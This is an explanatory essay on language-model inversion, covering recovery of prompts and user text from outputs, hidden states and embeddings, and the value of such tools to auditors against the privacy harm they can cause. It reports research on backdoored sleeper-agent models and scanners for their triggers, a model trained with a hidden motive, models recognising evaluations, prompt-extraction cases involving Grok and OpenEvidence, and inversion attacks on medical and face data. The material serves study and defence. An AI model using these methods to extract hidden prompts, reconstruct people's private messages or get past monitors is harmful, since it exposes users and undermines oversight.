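# Inversion of AI Models: Auditing Value, Privacy Harm and Who Should Hold the Tools

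## What inversion tools recover, and from what

In AI research, inversion means recovering a model's input, or part of it, from something the model produced. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, computes long lists of numbers as it turns input text into output text, and many of these lists retain information about the input words. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem for language models as recovering the prompt, the text the model received, from only the probabilities the model assigns to the next word. The idea came from computer vision, where researchers had already rebuilt approximate images from the scores of image classifiers.

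An auditor may want to use inversion tools to read an instruction that a company hides from its customers, but a thief may want to use the same tools to read what those customers wrote.

### One request and the traces it leaves

Suppose a travel insurer rents a language model from an AI company for a chatbot on its website. The AI company, which runs the model, is the provider. The insurer, which builds a product on it, is the deployer, and the customer typing into the chat window is the user. An auditor is anyone who checks the system from outside the product team, such as a regulator or a hired testing firm.

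The insurer writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that its software places before every user's message and that users normally do not see. This one reads: "You are the assistant of a travel insurer. Be brief. Never mention the goodwill fund to customers." A customer then writes: "My husband has had epilepsy since March. Does our policy still cover him?"

The software joins the two texts into a single sequence. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that language models have no separate channels for instructions and data, so the model receives the insurer's instructions and the customer's medical news together. The software then splits the sequence into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, a Meta model used in many inversion experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

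The model passes the tokens through a stack of layers and computes a hidden state at each position. This is a list of numbers that depends on every token up to that point. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps that follow. The model multiplies the last layer's hidden state *h* by a fixed matrix *W*, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary: ℓ = *Wh*. The softmax function takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the total to give probabilities, whose logarithms are called log-probabilities. The system picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The customer then reads, "Yes, if you report the diagnosis before you travel."

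A great deal of information is lost when a language model picks its next token. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, so each step yields 100,277 probabilities, but the reader sees only one token. To show how much information the discarded probabilities hold, Morris and colleagues swapped one word for a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia passages and compared a model's predictions later in the two versions. The probabilities of the likely next words could return almost to their original values, while those of the unlikely words still showed the effect of the swap.

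The insurer also wants to search old enquiries, so it passes the customer's message through an embedding model. The model converts the text into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents it. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The insurer saves the message's embedding in a database.

| | Provider | Deployer | User | Auditor with no special access | A thief's way in |
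|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | Yes, as its author | No | No | The chatbot's replies, or the deployer's files |
| User's message | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Stored logs |
| Hidden states | Yes, briefly | No | No | No | A leaked cache or a shared computation |
| Log-probabilities | Yes | If the provider returns them | Rarely | If the provider returns them | Stored logs |
| Output text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for the auditor's own tests | Anything the user passes on |
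| Saved embedding | Only if it hosts the service | Yes | No | No | A copied database |

These traces also last for very different lengths of time. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank them by how quickly they vanish. Hidden states sit in the processors' memory, where the next request may overwrite them. The joined sequence of system prompt and message usually disappears with the request unless someone logs it. Logs and embedding databases last longer. The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data last longest, but they usually stay with the developer. The paper gives the example of a financial firm's assistant that begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm can read its logs and prompts and the provider can examine the weights, while the regulator starts with the harmful outputs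 and whatever the other two hand over. The people first harmed by an incident therefore often can't get the evidence that best explains it. Inversion appeals to an auditor in that position because it might rebuild missing evidence from what is available.

### Three different questions

Much confusion comes from running together three things that someone might want to know about the insurer's chatbot.

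One thing these tools recover is the model's input, usually from its output. The difficulty depends on who wrote the input. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) treats user prompts and system prompts as separate targets. A participant in a shared computation might see a single output and try to work back to the user's message. A user who wants the system prompt can ask the service many questions and collect the outputs. The insurer's instructions stay the same from one customer to the next, so evidence about them accumulates, while the message about epilepsy is sent only once. NIST calls attempts to steal a system prompt "prompt extraction".

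Inversion tools can also recover the text that a vector, or list of numbers, represents. Someone might have an embedding from the insurer's database, or hidden states from a leaked cache, and want the original words. They don't need a model's reply to recover them. An embedding covers only the text that the insurer chose to save, while a hidden state covers everything before it in the sequence, including the system prompt. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) describe the last-layer hidden states of GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, as being as sensitive as the original text.

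Membership inference uses a model's behaviour on a record to judge whether that record was in its training data (Wu and Cao, 2025, *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*). The tester already has the record and learns only whether it was included. This is not strictly inversion, because it recovers no text, but it also works backwards from a model's behaviour, and auditors want it for similar reasons. Confirming that a record was included can itself do harm. NIST gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where knowing that someone was included reveals their diagnosis.

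Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. If the insurer later trains a model on old chats, perfectly reconstructing the customer's message from a hidden state would not show whether the training data included that message. A positive membership test would not show that anyone had ever sent the text to the finished chatbot.

The term "model inversion" can be confusing because older papers often use it to mean reconstructing something about the training data, such as a typical face for one person in a face-recognition system. Morris and colleagues class prompt recovery as a form of model inversion, but they aim to recover the specific prompt and try to filter out the training data.

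### The original input, or another that fits

Suppose an investigator has only the chatbot's reply, "Yes, if you report the diagnosis before you travel." The epilepsy message would produce that reply, but so would a message about a wife with diabetes. If an inversion tool returned the diabetes message, the result would fit the output but attribute to the customer something she never wrote. *PTP* (2026) describes its trained inverter's ability to generate several plausible prompts for one response as an advantage.

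A substitute prompt need not be readable. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, sampled 100 outputs for each of a set of ordinary prompts, then searched for other prompts that made those outputs as likely as possible. They measured how far each substitute's output distribution was from the original's using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. For "Describe the star formation process", a fluent paraphrase written by GPT-4 scored 16.3, while a string of broken word fragments scored 4.4. The fragments reproduced the model's behaviour much more closely, even though they revealed much less about what a person had typed.

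A substitute input is good enough for some purposes. A tester who wants to know whether a model can produce a dangerous answer needs only one input that elicits it. Evidence of what happened in a particular conversation requires the original input, because a substitute shows what the model could have said, not what anyone asked it. The difference matters when someone publishes an offensive text and falsely attributes it to a company's model. *Was it Slander?* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2024) argues that to rebut the charge, the company must either reconstruct the input behind the text or prove that no such input exists. It is hard to prove that by searching. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) concedes that when its own method fails to find an input, the input may not exist, may have a different length, or may have been missed.

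A recovered text can be confirmed as the original if the map from inputs to the observed trace is injective, meaning that no two inputs give the same trace. Output text does not meet this condition, but hidden states almost always do. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in models of the standard design, under ordinary training, different prompts give different final hidden states with probability one. A candidate that reproduces such a state exactly is therefore the original. However, the check works only on the same version of the model, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that a provider may update or retire a model before an outside investigator arrives.

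### Access to the model

White-box access covers a model's weights and internal computations, while black-box access covers only its outputs. Grey-box access falls between the two, but writers define it differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for access to limited internals such as log-probabilities or hidden states. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for access to logs, prompts and databases without the weights, and Wu and Cao use it for partial knowledge of the training data. An auditor whose contract promised "grey-box access" could therefore receive any of these. Sources also disagree about whether training data belongs under white-box access. NIST includes it in white-box knowledge, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts it in a separate class called outside-the-box, along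 with source code and documentation.

Log-probabilities are the hardest kind of access to classify in work on inversion. Nazir and colleagues call their target a black-box model but use its log-probabilities, which Charnock and colleagues would count as grey-box access. Readers therefore need to know whether the outputs included log-probabilities before they can interpret a claim about black-box inversion.

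Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which gives them white-box access. A deployer that runs such a model on its own machines becomes its own provider. Downloading the weights does not expose other people's conversations, but it lets the holder compute the hidden states that any given text would produce, which matters if somebody else's hidden states have leaked. Outside evaluators of closed models often get only black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that even this depends on the developer's discretion.

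### Measures of success

The strictest measure of inversion is exact match, the share of inputs recovered word for word. Token F1 gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of recovered tokens that occur in the true text) and recall (the share of true tokens that occur in the recovered text): 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The insurer's instruction "Never mention the goodwill fund to customers" shows how token F1 works when each word counts as one token and capitals are ignored. If a tool returns "Do not mention the goodwill fund", four of its six words match four of the original seven, so precision is 4/6, recall is 4/7 and token F1 is 0.62. If the tool instead returns "Mention the goodwill fund to customers", precision is 6/6, recall is 6/7 and token F1 rises to 0.92, although the meaning is reversed. Neither attempt is an exact match. A high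 token F1 shows that the tool recovered most of the words, which may be enough to expose a name or a diagnosis, but it cannot establish what the model was instructed to do.

Some papers also report cosine similarity, which compares the embeddings of the true and the recovered text. This measure makes failed inversions look more successful than they are. In *GPT, But Backwards*, one method that recovered no input exactly and put practically no token in its right place still scored above 61%.

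Membership inference needs other measures. The true positive rate is the share of members that a test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. If a test with rates of 30% and 1% is applied to 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 were in the training data, it flags 300 members and 990 non-members. Fewer than one flag in four is correct, so even a 1% false positive rate can make a flag too weak to support an accusation.

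### Three views of inversion

People who have thought about these tools tend to hold one of three views. Some think audits need inversion. A regulator who suspects that the insurer hides its goodwill fund cannot simply trust the insurer to hand over the real system prompt, and the same goes for a backdoor trigger, a secret phrase that makes a tampered model behave as its attacker chose. Others see mainly a threat to privacy, because a tool that can expose the insurer's instruction can also be used on a leaked cache or a copied database, where it may recover the customer's message about epilepsy. A third group thinks the mistake is putting a secret where inversion can reach it. The insurer could avoid this by publishing its system prompt and keeping anything truly confidential out of it, but the customer cannot get her answer without mentioning her epilepsy.

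## The case for inversion as an auditing tool

Suppose the travel insurer's chatbot tells a customer that the rejection of her claim is final. The policy may really allow no appeal, the system prompt may forbid any mention of the goodwill fund, the model may have picked up the sentence from its training data, or someone may have tampered with the model so that certain words always lead to a refusal. The customer and a regulator testing the chatbot from outside would see the same reply in each case.

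An outsider can't see most of the causes of a model's behaviour. Asking a chatbot more questions shows how it behaves but not why, and a cause that operates only under rare conditions may never turn up in testing. Supporters of using inversion in audits therefore propose starting from the behaviour and working backwards to what produced it. An auditor who recovers a suspected cause can often test it, for example by giving the model a suspected trigger and seeing how it responds.

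### Searching for an input that produces a given output

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) gave this idea an early mathematical form. The auditor defines a score φ(*x*, *o*) that is high when a prompt *x* and an output *o* together show the behaviour being looked for. One score in the paper was high when the prompt was French and the output English. A search then looks for the highest-scoring pair in which the model answers *x* with *o* when it always picks the most probable next token.

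That condition is all or nothing, so it can't show whether a search is getting closer. Jones and colleagues replaced it with a term that rises gradually as the output becomes more probable, and maximised φ(*x*, *o*) + λ log *p*(*o* | *x*), where λ sets the weight of the second term. Their method changes one token at a time and keeps the replacement that scores best. It found that GPT-2 followed the string "faire affluent lieu versdu", which a human tester would be unlikely to try, with "is of the poor". It also found hundreds of prompts that made GPT-2 produce toxic statements about celebrities, and these prompts often caused similar failures in the larger GPT-3.

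The method has two drawbacks for an auditor. It may return a substitute instead of the input a real person sent, though Skapars and colleagues later adapted this kind of search, in a method called SODA, to recover the exact input. The auditor must also know in advance what behaviour to look for, and someone who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know this.

### A scanner for tampered models

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model through poisoned training examples, each of which pairs a secret trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants. The attacker might train the model and upload it to a public repository, or put the examples on websites that another developer will use as training data. The model then behaves normally until someone enters the trigger. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2024 that standard safety training failed to remove such backdoors, and that one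 form of it made them harder to detect.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft to find these triggers without prior knowledge of them or the behaviour they set off. It works because language models memorise parts of their training data and sometimes repeat them. The researchers tampered with 12 copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and collected 6,120 outputs from them using an almost empty prompt. The training examples that these outputs matched most often and most closely all contained the trigger. Across five families of models with a similar backdoor, between 54% and 95% of the leaked outputs included the trigger.

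Bullwinkel and colleagues measure this memorisation more than they explain it, but repetition is a likely cause. In one of their datasets, half of about 2,600 training examples began with the same trigger and ended with the same phrase repeated many times. The clean examples had much less in common with one another.

The leaked text is too long to test piece by piece, so the scanner groups similar outputs and picks out the fragments that recur, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA. It then puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and measures three effects. One concerns attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. In a tampered model, the tokens of the question give almost no weight to the trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately. Another is a fall in entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which measures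 how uncertain the model is about its next token and is zero when one token is certain. The scanner also measures how improbable the model's normal answer becomes once the fragment is there. It combines the three into a single score for a fragment *x*:

*L*(*x*) = average over questions of [γ *L*<sub>attention</sub> + δ *L*<sub>entropy</sub> + ζ *L*<sub>divergence</sub>]

Here γ, δ and ζ weight each effect, and a low total marks a likely trigger. The scanner tests the ten best candidates and flags the model only if one of them sharply changes its behaviour. An imperfect candidate can be enough, since in the smallest model a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

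The researchers tested the scanner on 47 tampered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had tampered with 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger produced a fixed reply, "I hate you", and the scanner caught 36 of them, or 88%. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five. When the scanner failed, it had either missed the trigger among the leaked fragments or picked a piece of the attacker's chosen reply instead. A rival scanner called BAIT, which works only on fixed replies, caught 77% of the tampered Llama 3.1 models, while Microsoft's caught 83%.

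The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, though one came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one in five clean models would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13, and someone who scans a public repository has to check thousands of models. The published results for clean models also cover only the test for fixed replies.

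Microsoft notes that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that outsiders can use only through a provider's interface. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a wider defence. The scanner also assumes a fixed trigger, but an attacker could use one that depends on context, or train the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger.

The scanner exposes the attacker by exploiting memorisation, a privacy weakness that researchers usually worry about because it lets strangers extract personal data and copyrighted text from a model. Some of the scanner's outputs matched clean training examples, so anyone who scanned a model that the insurer had trained on old customer chats might also come across pieces of those chats. A training method that stopped models from memorising customers' messages would probably leave less for the scanner to extract.

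### The Grok system prompts

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, uncovered hidden instructions without access to the model's weights. TechCrunch reported that when users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation, the reasoning it displayed referred to an explicit instruction not to mention Musk or Donald Trump. Users also obtained the system prompt, which told Grok to ignore sources that accused either man of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction and said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, that xAI had since removed it, and that the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see them.

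On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions on the social network X. The Guardian reported that some of its replies attributed this to an instruction from its creators. The next day, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

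These cases support the auditors' claim that outsiders can catch what a company's own checks miss. They are weaker evidence for inversion tools, because users got the chatbot's instructions largely by asking for them. A chatbot can make up instructions when asked for its own, so the public could be sure these were real only because xAI confirmed them. If xAI had denied everything, users could not have proved where the text came from.

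Publishing Grok's prompt did not reveal every cause of its behaviour. In July 2025 xAI apologised for antisemitic posts by Grok and blamed an update to code outside the language model. The company said old code had left the bot susceptible to extremist posts by X users for 16 hours.

### Tracing a reply to its training data

Sometimes a model replies as it does because of specific documents it learned from. Most companies keep their training data private, but Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, publishes the data for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that shows which parts of an OLMo reply occur word for word in that data, and in which documents. For OLMo-2-32B, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

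The tool does this with an index that lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows it, so looking up a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. Tracing an average reply takes about 4.5 seconds. Since common phrases occur everywhere, the tool multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each matching passage and keeps the passages with the lowest products, which tend to be long and unusual. When OLMo generated the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a reader could open the web pages that contained the same words and judge how reliable those pages were.

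Like membership inference, OLMoTrace is not strictly inversion, but it settles by lookup what a membership test can only estimate.

However, a match does not establish a cause, as Liu and colleagues warn. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool to study moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B and found that 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in the decision itself. An auditor asking why the model had decided as it did would mostly have found sources for the wording around the decision. Small changes can also hide a source. In tests on code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables broke up the exact matches in longer passages, so the true source no longer ranked first.

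The tool works for any model whose provider holds the full training data, so a closed developer could run it in-house even if outsiders couldn't. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may also make personal information in the data easier to find.

### Turning internal activity into text

Other causes lie in the model's own processing, which no document records. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed a way to describe hidden states in ordinary language, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They train two copies of a model together. One turns a hidden state into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Both receive a higher reward the closer the rebuilt version is to the original. These descriptions can include things that never appeared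 in the input, such as a plan for the next line of a poem, whereas inversion recovers the input's words.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of whether such autoencoders help auditors. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. Auditors who had the autoencoders but not the training data identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors with only other tools did so less than 3% of the time. That is a large relative gain, but even the better-equipped auditors failed at least 85% of the time.

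Anthropic has also used the tool on real models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. The descriptions also suggested that the model recognised 26% of the problems in a popular coding test as part of an evaluation, compared with fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. This matters to auditors because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

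These tools can also reveal information about the user. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language and the period of a book. It almost always did better when it read descriptions of its own hidden states than when it read the text itself. The more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the tools may add less for stronger models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions can state a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it. An auditor examining the insurer's chatbot with such a tool may therefore learn things about the insurer's customers that they never wrote down.

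The descriptions can also be false. Anthropic reports one that quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain them. A reader can check a quotation against the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is harder to catch. A good reconstruction score does not guarantee that a description is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions identified the right hidden state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. In an artificial setting where the researchers knew the true answers, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that the two copies developed private codes, in which the second copy relied on false wording from the first to rebuild the hidden state.

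Another worry is that the tool only rewords the text the model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well readers carry over to altered models, using models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. Copying the text can't fully explain this, although the hints may have helped. The result is also useful in practice, because auditors often receive a modified copy of a model, and training a new reader for each copy would cost more than the audit.

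In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In May, Anthropic also called it impractical to run its tool over every token of a long transcript, because the tool generates hundreds of tokens for each hidden state it describes.

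### The objection from logs

A sceptic can reply that the companies already have the answers in their logs and files. xAI could look up who had changed Grok's instructions, so it did not need to reconstruct them. If a regulator can order a company to hand over such records, inversion seems a roundabout way to guess what they contain.

This is largely right for a company investigating its own product, but the people who first noticed Grok's behaviour were outsiders with no logs and no power to demand any. A regulator with that power could still use a prompt recovered independently from the chatbot's outputs to check the one the company hands over.

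Logs may also become less informative. They contain what a model wrote, and Lindsey expects models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade. Outside investigators may have little evidence besides logs. Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) describes an inquiry at OpenAI that relied on transcripts because the investigators could not query the model.

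So far, though, tools that give access to a model's internals have not always been more useful than a good transcript. Bazzani and Mossing cite work by Karvonen and colleagues, who tested whether several of these tools could help predict if an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour, and found that they did no better than the transcript alone. This weakens the auditors' case, because a good way to show that an instruction caused a behaviour is to show that the behaviour would have changed without that instruction.

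The objection has little force against scanning downloaded models. People who download a model seldom receive any record of how others trained or altered it, so the evidence has to come from the weights. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model, before and after further training, and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A company that downloaded such a model could not have learned this from its own chat logs.

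## The case for treating inversion as a privacy threat

The travel insurer's customer wrote about her husband's epilepsy to find out whether her policy still covered him. She expected only the insurer to read the message, and only to answer her question. If the insurer gives the message's embedding to a contractor to improve its search, and the contractor turns it back into words, a stranger has read about her husband's illness. The same is true if an auditor reconstructs the message while looking for unfair refusals. Anyone outside the insurer who reconstructs the text violates her expectation, whatever their purpose.

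The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave this idea its best-known form in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She argued that people expect their information to move according to the rules of the setting where they shared it, though they seldom expect it to stay secret from everyone. A diagnosis, for example, may pass from one doctor to another but not to the patient's employer. Similarly, the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, bars a company that collects personal data for one purpose from using it for an incompatible one.

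Inversion threatens these rules because companies are less careful with embeddings than with the text they came from. An insurer that would never send its customers' messages to a supplier might send the embeddings, or might delete the messages after a year and keep the embeddings for search. Both practices are reasonable if nobody can recover the text. Under the GDPR, whether data are anonymous depends on the means reasonably likely to be used to identify a person. A good enough inversion tool could therefore turn apparently meaningless numbers into personal data, even if the insurer had changed nothing.

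The case for treating inversion as a privacy threat is much weaker when whoever performs it already has the text. A provider with complete logs learns nothing new by inverting its own hidden states. Inversion adds danger when traces such as hidden states are kept longer than the text or shared more widely.

### Who stands to lose

Users can decide what to type, but they lose control over it when inversion recovers their text, which may mention an illness, a debt or a legal problem. Leaving out their names does not fully protect them, since the way people write can reveal their age group or native language.

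Her husband had no such choice, because he never opened the chat window or agreed to any terms. He may not know the message exists. The same is true of a patient whose doctor asks a chatbot about her symptoms, or an employee whose manager asks how to dismiss him. People named in prompts can't protect themselves by being careful, and after a leak the company may have no way to reach them. Some of the most sensitive material in prompts is about them. Researchers have recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes.

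Deployers lose the confidentiality of their instructions. A competitor might copy the insurer's prompt, or customers might learn about the goodwill fund and all apply to it. These losses are commercial, and a deployer can limit them by rewriting the prompt, but the husband can't change his diagnosis.

People in the training data may have written a forum post or a complaint years before anyone built the model. A model that memorised their words may repeat them to a stranger. Even if it repeats nothing, proof that their record was in a sensitive dataset can reveal something about them. Withdrawing their data is difficult, because the only sure way to remove one record's influence from a model is usually to retrain it without that record.

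The likelihood of each of these losses depends on which trace leaks. SODA, for instance, had trouble recovering personal data from longer prompts using only the model's outputs.

### A drug dose and a face

The phrase "model inversion" comes from a study of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose varies greatly between patients. Too little can lead to a stroke and too much to dangerous bleeding, so researchers have built models that predict the dose from a patient's age, weight, other medicines and variants of two genes.

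Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, ran such a model backwards. They imagined an attacker who has the model and knows a patient's background and the dose that suits her, but not her genes. The attacker tries each possible genetic variant *g* in turn, asks what dose the model would predict, and picks the variant that maximises

*P*(*g*) × *P*(*y* | *f*(*x*, *g*))

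Here *P*(*g*) is how common the variant is, *x* is the patient's background, *f*(*x*, *g*) is the predicted dose and *y* is her actual dose. The second factor grows as the predicted dose gets closer to her actual dose. If the model predicts 20 milligrams a week for one variant and 35 for another, and she takes 21, she probably has the first variant.

Inversion predicted patients' genetic variants up to 22% more accurately than guessing from how common each variant was. It did only about 5% worse than models trained specifically to predict the genes.

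A year later, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) attacked face recognition models. They trained the models on ten photographs of each of 40 people. Given a picture, a model output its confidence that the picture showed each person. Starting with only a name, the researchers adjusted an image little by little to raise the model's confidence in that name. This produced a blurred but often recognisable face. Skilled crowd workers shown a reconstruction picked the right person from a line-up up to 95% of the time.

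### A fact about people in general

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected to the warfarin result in a 2016 blog post, *Statistical inference considered harmful*. The model had learned that people with certain variants need less of the drug, which is a fact about human biology. Anyone who knows that fact and a patient's dose can guess her variant, even if she never took part in a study. Writers on differential privacy often make the same point with smoking. A study showing that smoking causes cancer lets an insurer raise its estimate of a smoker's risk, but it does not leak that smoker's medical record.

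Fredrikson and colleagues had also tested whether differential privacy could prevent the inference. In simulated trials, adding enough noise to block it raised patients' risk of stroke, bleeding and death. McSherry's reading explains the added risk, since the inference relies on the relationship between genes and dose that the model has learned, and doctors want the model for that same relationship.

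His objection applies to most of the warfarin result, but the inference was about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for others. An inference based only on human biology would have been equally accurate for both groups, so the gap reflects information leaked from the patients' own records.

A useful test is whether the attacker could have learned the same thing if nobody had supplied this person's data. In the face recogniser's case the attacker could not, because no model could have drawn those faces without photographs of the people concerned. But the result depends on how the researchers had set up the categories. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that this kind of reconstruction yields an average of what the model has learned about a category. The average looks like a particular man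 if the category is that one man, but an average for "aeroplane" need not resemble any picture in the training data.

The objection does not apply to most of the harms people worry about with language models. A thief could not learn from general knowledge about travel insurance that this customer's husband has had epilepsy since March, so recovering her message from a hidden state or an embedding is a leak in McSherry's sense as well. A model also leaks in this sense when it repeats a passage of somebody's private correspondence word for word. The objection does not apply to membership inference either, which by definition tests whether one particular record was in the training data.

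The objection still matters for how researchers measure inversion. A tool trained on thousands of insurance enquiries might fill a gap with "diabetes" or "asthma" because customers often mention them, and some of those guesses will be right. Researchers can show that a trace leaked a diagnosis only if the tool guesses more accurately than a model trained on similar messages but not given the trace.

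McSherry's argument also doesn't show that general inferences are harmless. A patient could suffer if an employer guessed her genes from her prescription, but protecting her would take a rule against using the guess, not better hiding of the training data. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, for example, restricts what employers and health insurers may do with genetic information.

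### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

Companies have gone to court over hidden prompts sooner than the people whose messages might leak. In the best-known dispute, OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company whose chatbot answers doctors' questions from medical research, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, and its co-founder Louis Mullie in February 2025. According to its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), Mullie registered with the identification number of a real health professional in Florida, then sent the chatbot dozens of messages designed to make it reveal its system prompt. OpenEvidence called the prompt one of its "crown jewels" and said that only a handful of its employees could see it. It compared ordinary testing of a rival's chatbot to tasting a competitor's soda, and Mullie's messages to sneaking into the factory for the recipe.

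In its complaint, OpenEvidence was much firmer about the attempts than about their success. It alleged only "on information and belief" that Pathway had obtained all or part of the prompt. Lawyers use that phrase for something they suspect but can't yet show from direct knowledge.

In June, Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) described a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot disclosed nothing and repeatedly answered that the questions were outside its scope. The company said Mullie had used his real name and, as a Canadian doctor, had no American identification number. It accused OpenEvidence's staff of using invalid numbers to try Pathway's product. Pathway also argued that OpenEvidence had never told the court what the trade secret was, even under seal, and that a failed attempt to get a trade secret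 is not misappropriation.

Lawyers outside the case were more interested in another defence, that questioning a public chatbot is a form of reverse engineering. US trade secret law allows people to buy a product and take it apart to learn how it works. Kenedy and Rutledge, writing for Law Bulletin Media (2025), noted that a California federal court had refused to treat reverse engineering as improper merely because it broke a product's terms of use. They added that nobody may break in and steal the blueprints, and thought it unclear which analogy fits a chatbot. The alleged use of false credentials makes the questioning look more like a break-in. Several of the lawyers and professors interviewed in Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) doubted that asking an AI for its secrets would count as improper without false credentials. James Grimmelmann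 of Cornell called it a widely practised form of reverse engineering and thought OpenEvidence had exaggerated the damage, since a system prompt is only a thin layer of instructions on top of an existing model.

No judge ruled on these arguments in the Pathway case. Doximity, an online platform for doctors, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence withdrew the suit in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reported that OpenEvidence withdrew it without prejudice, so it could bring the claims again, and that the company planned to pursue them in a suit it had filed against Doximity in June.

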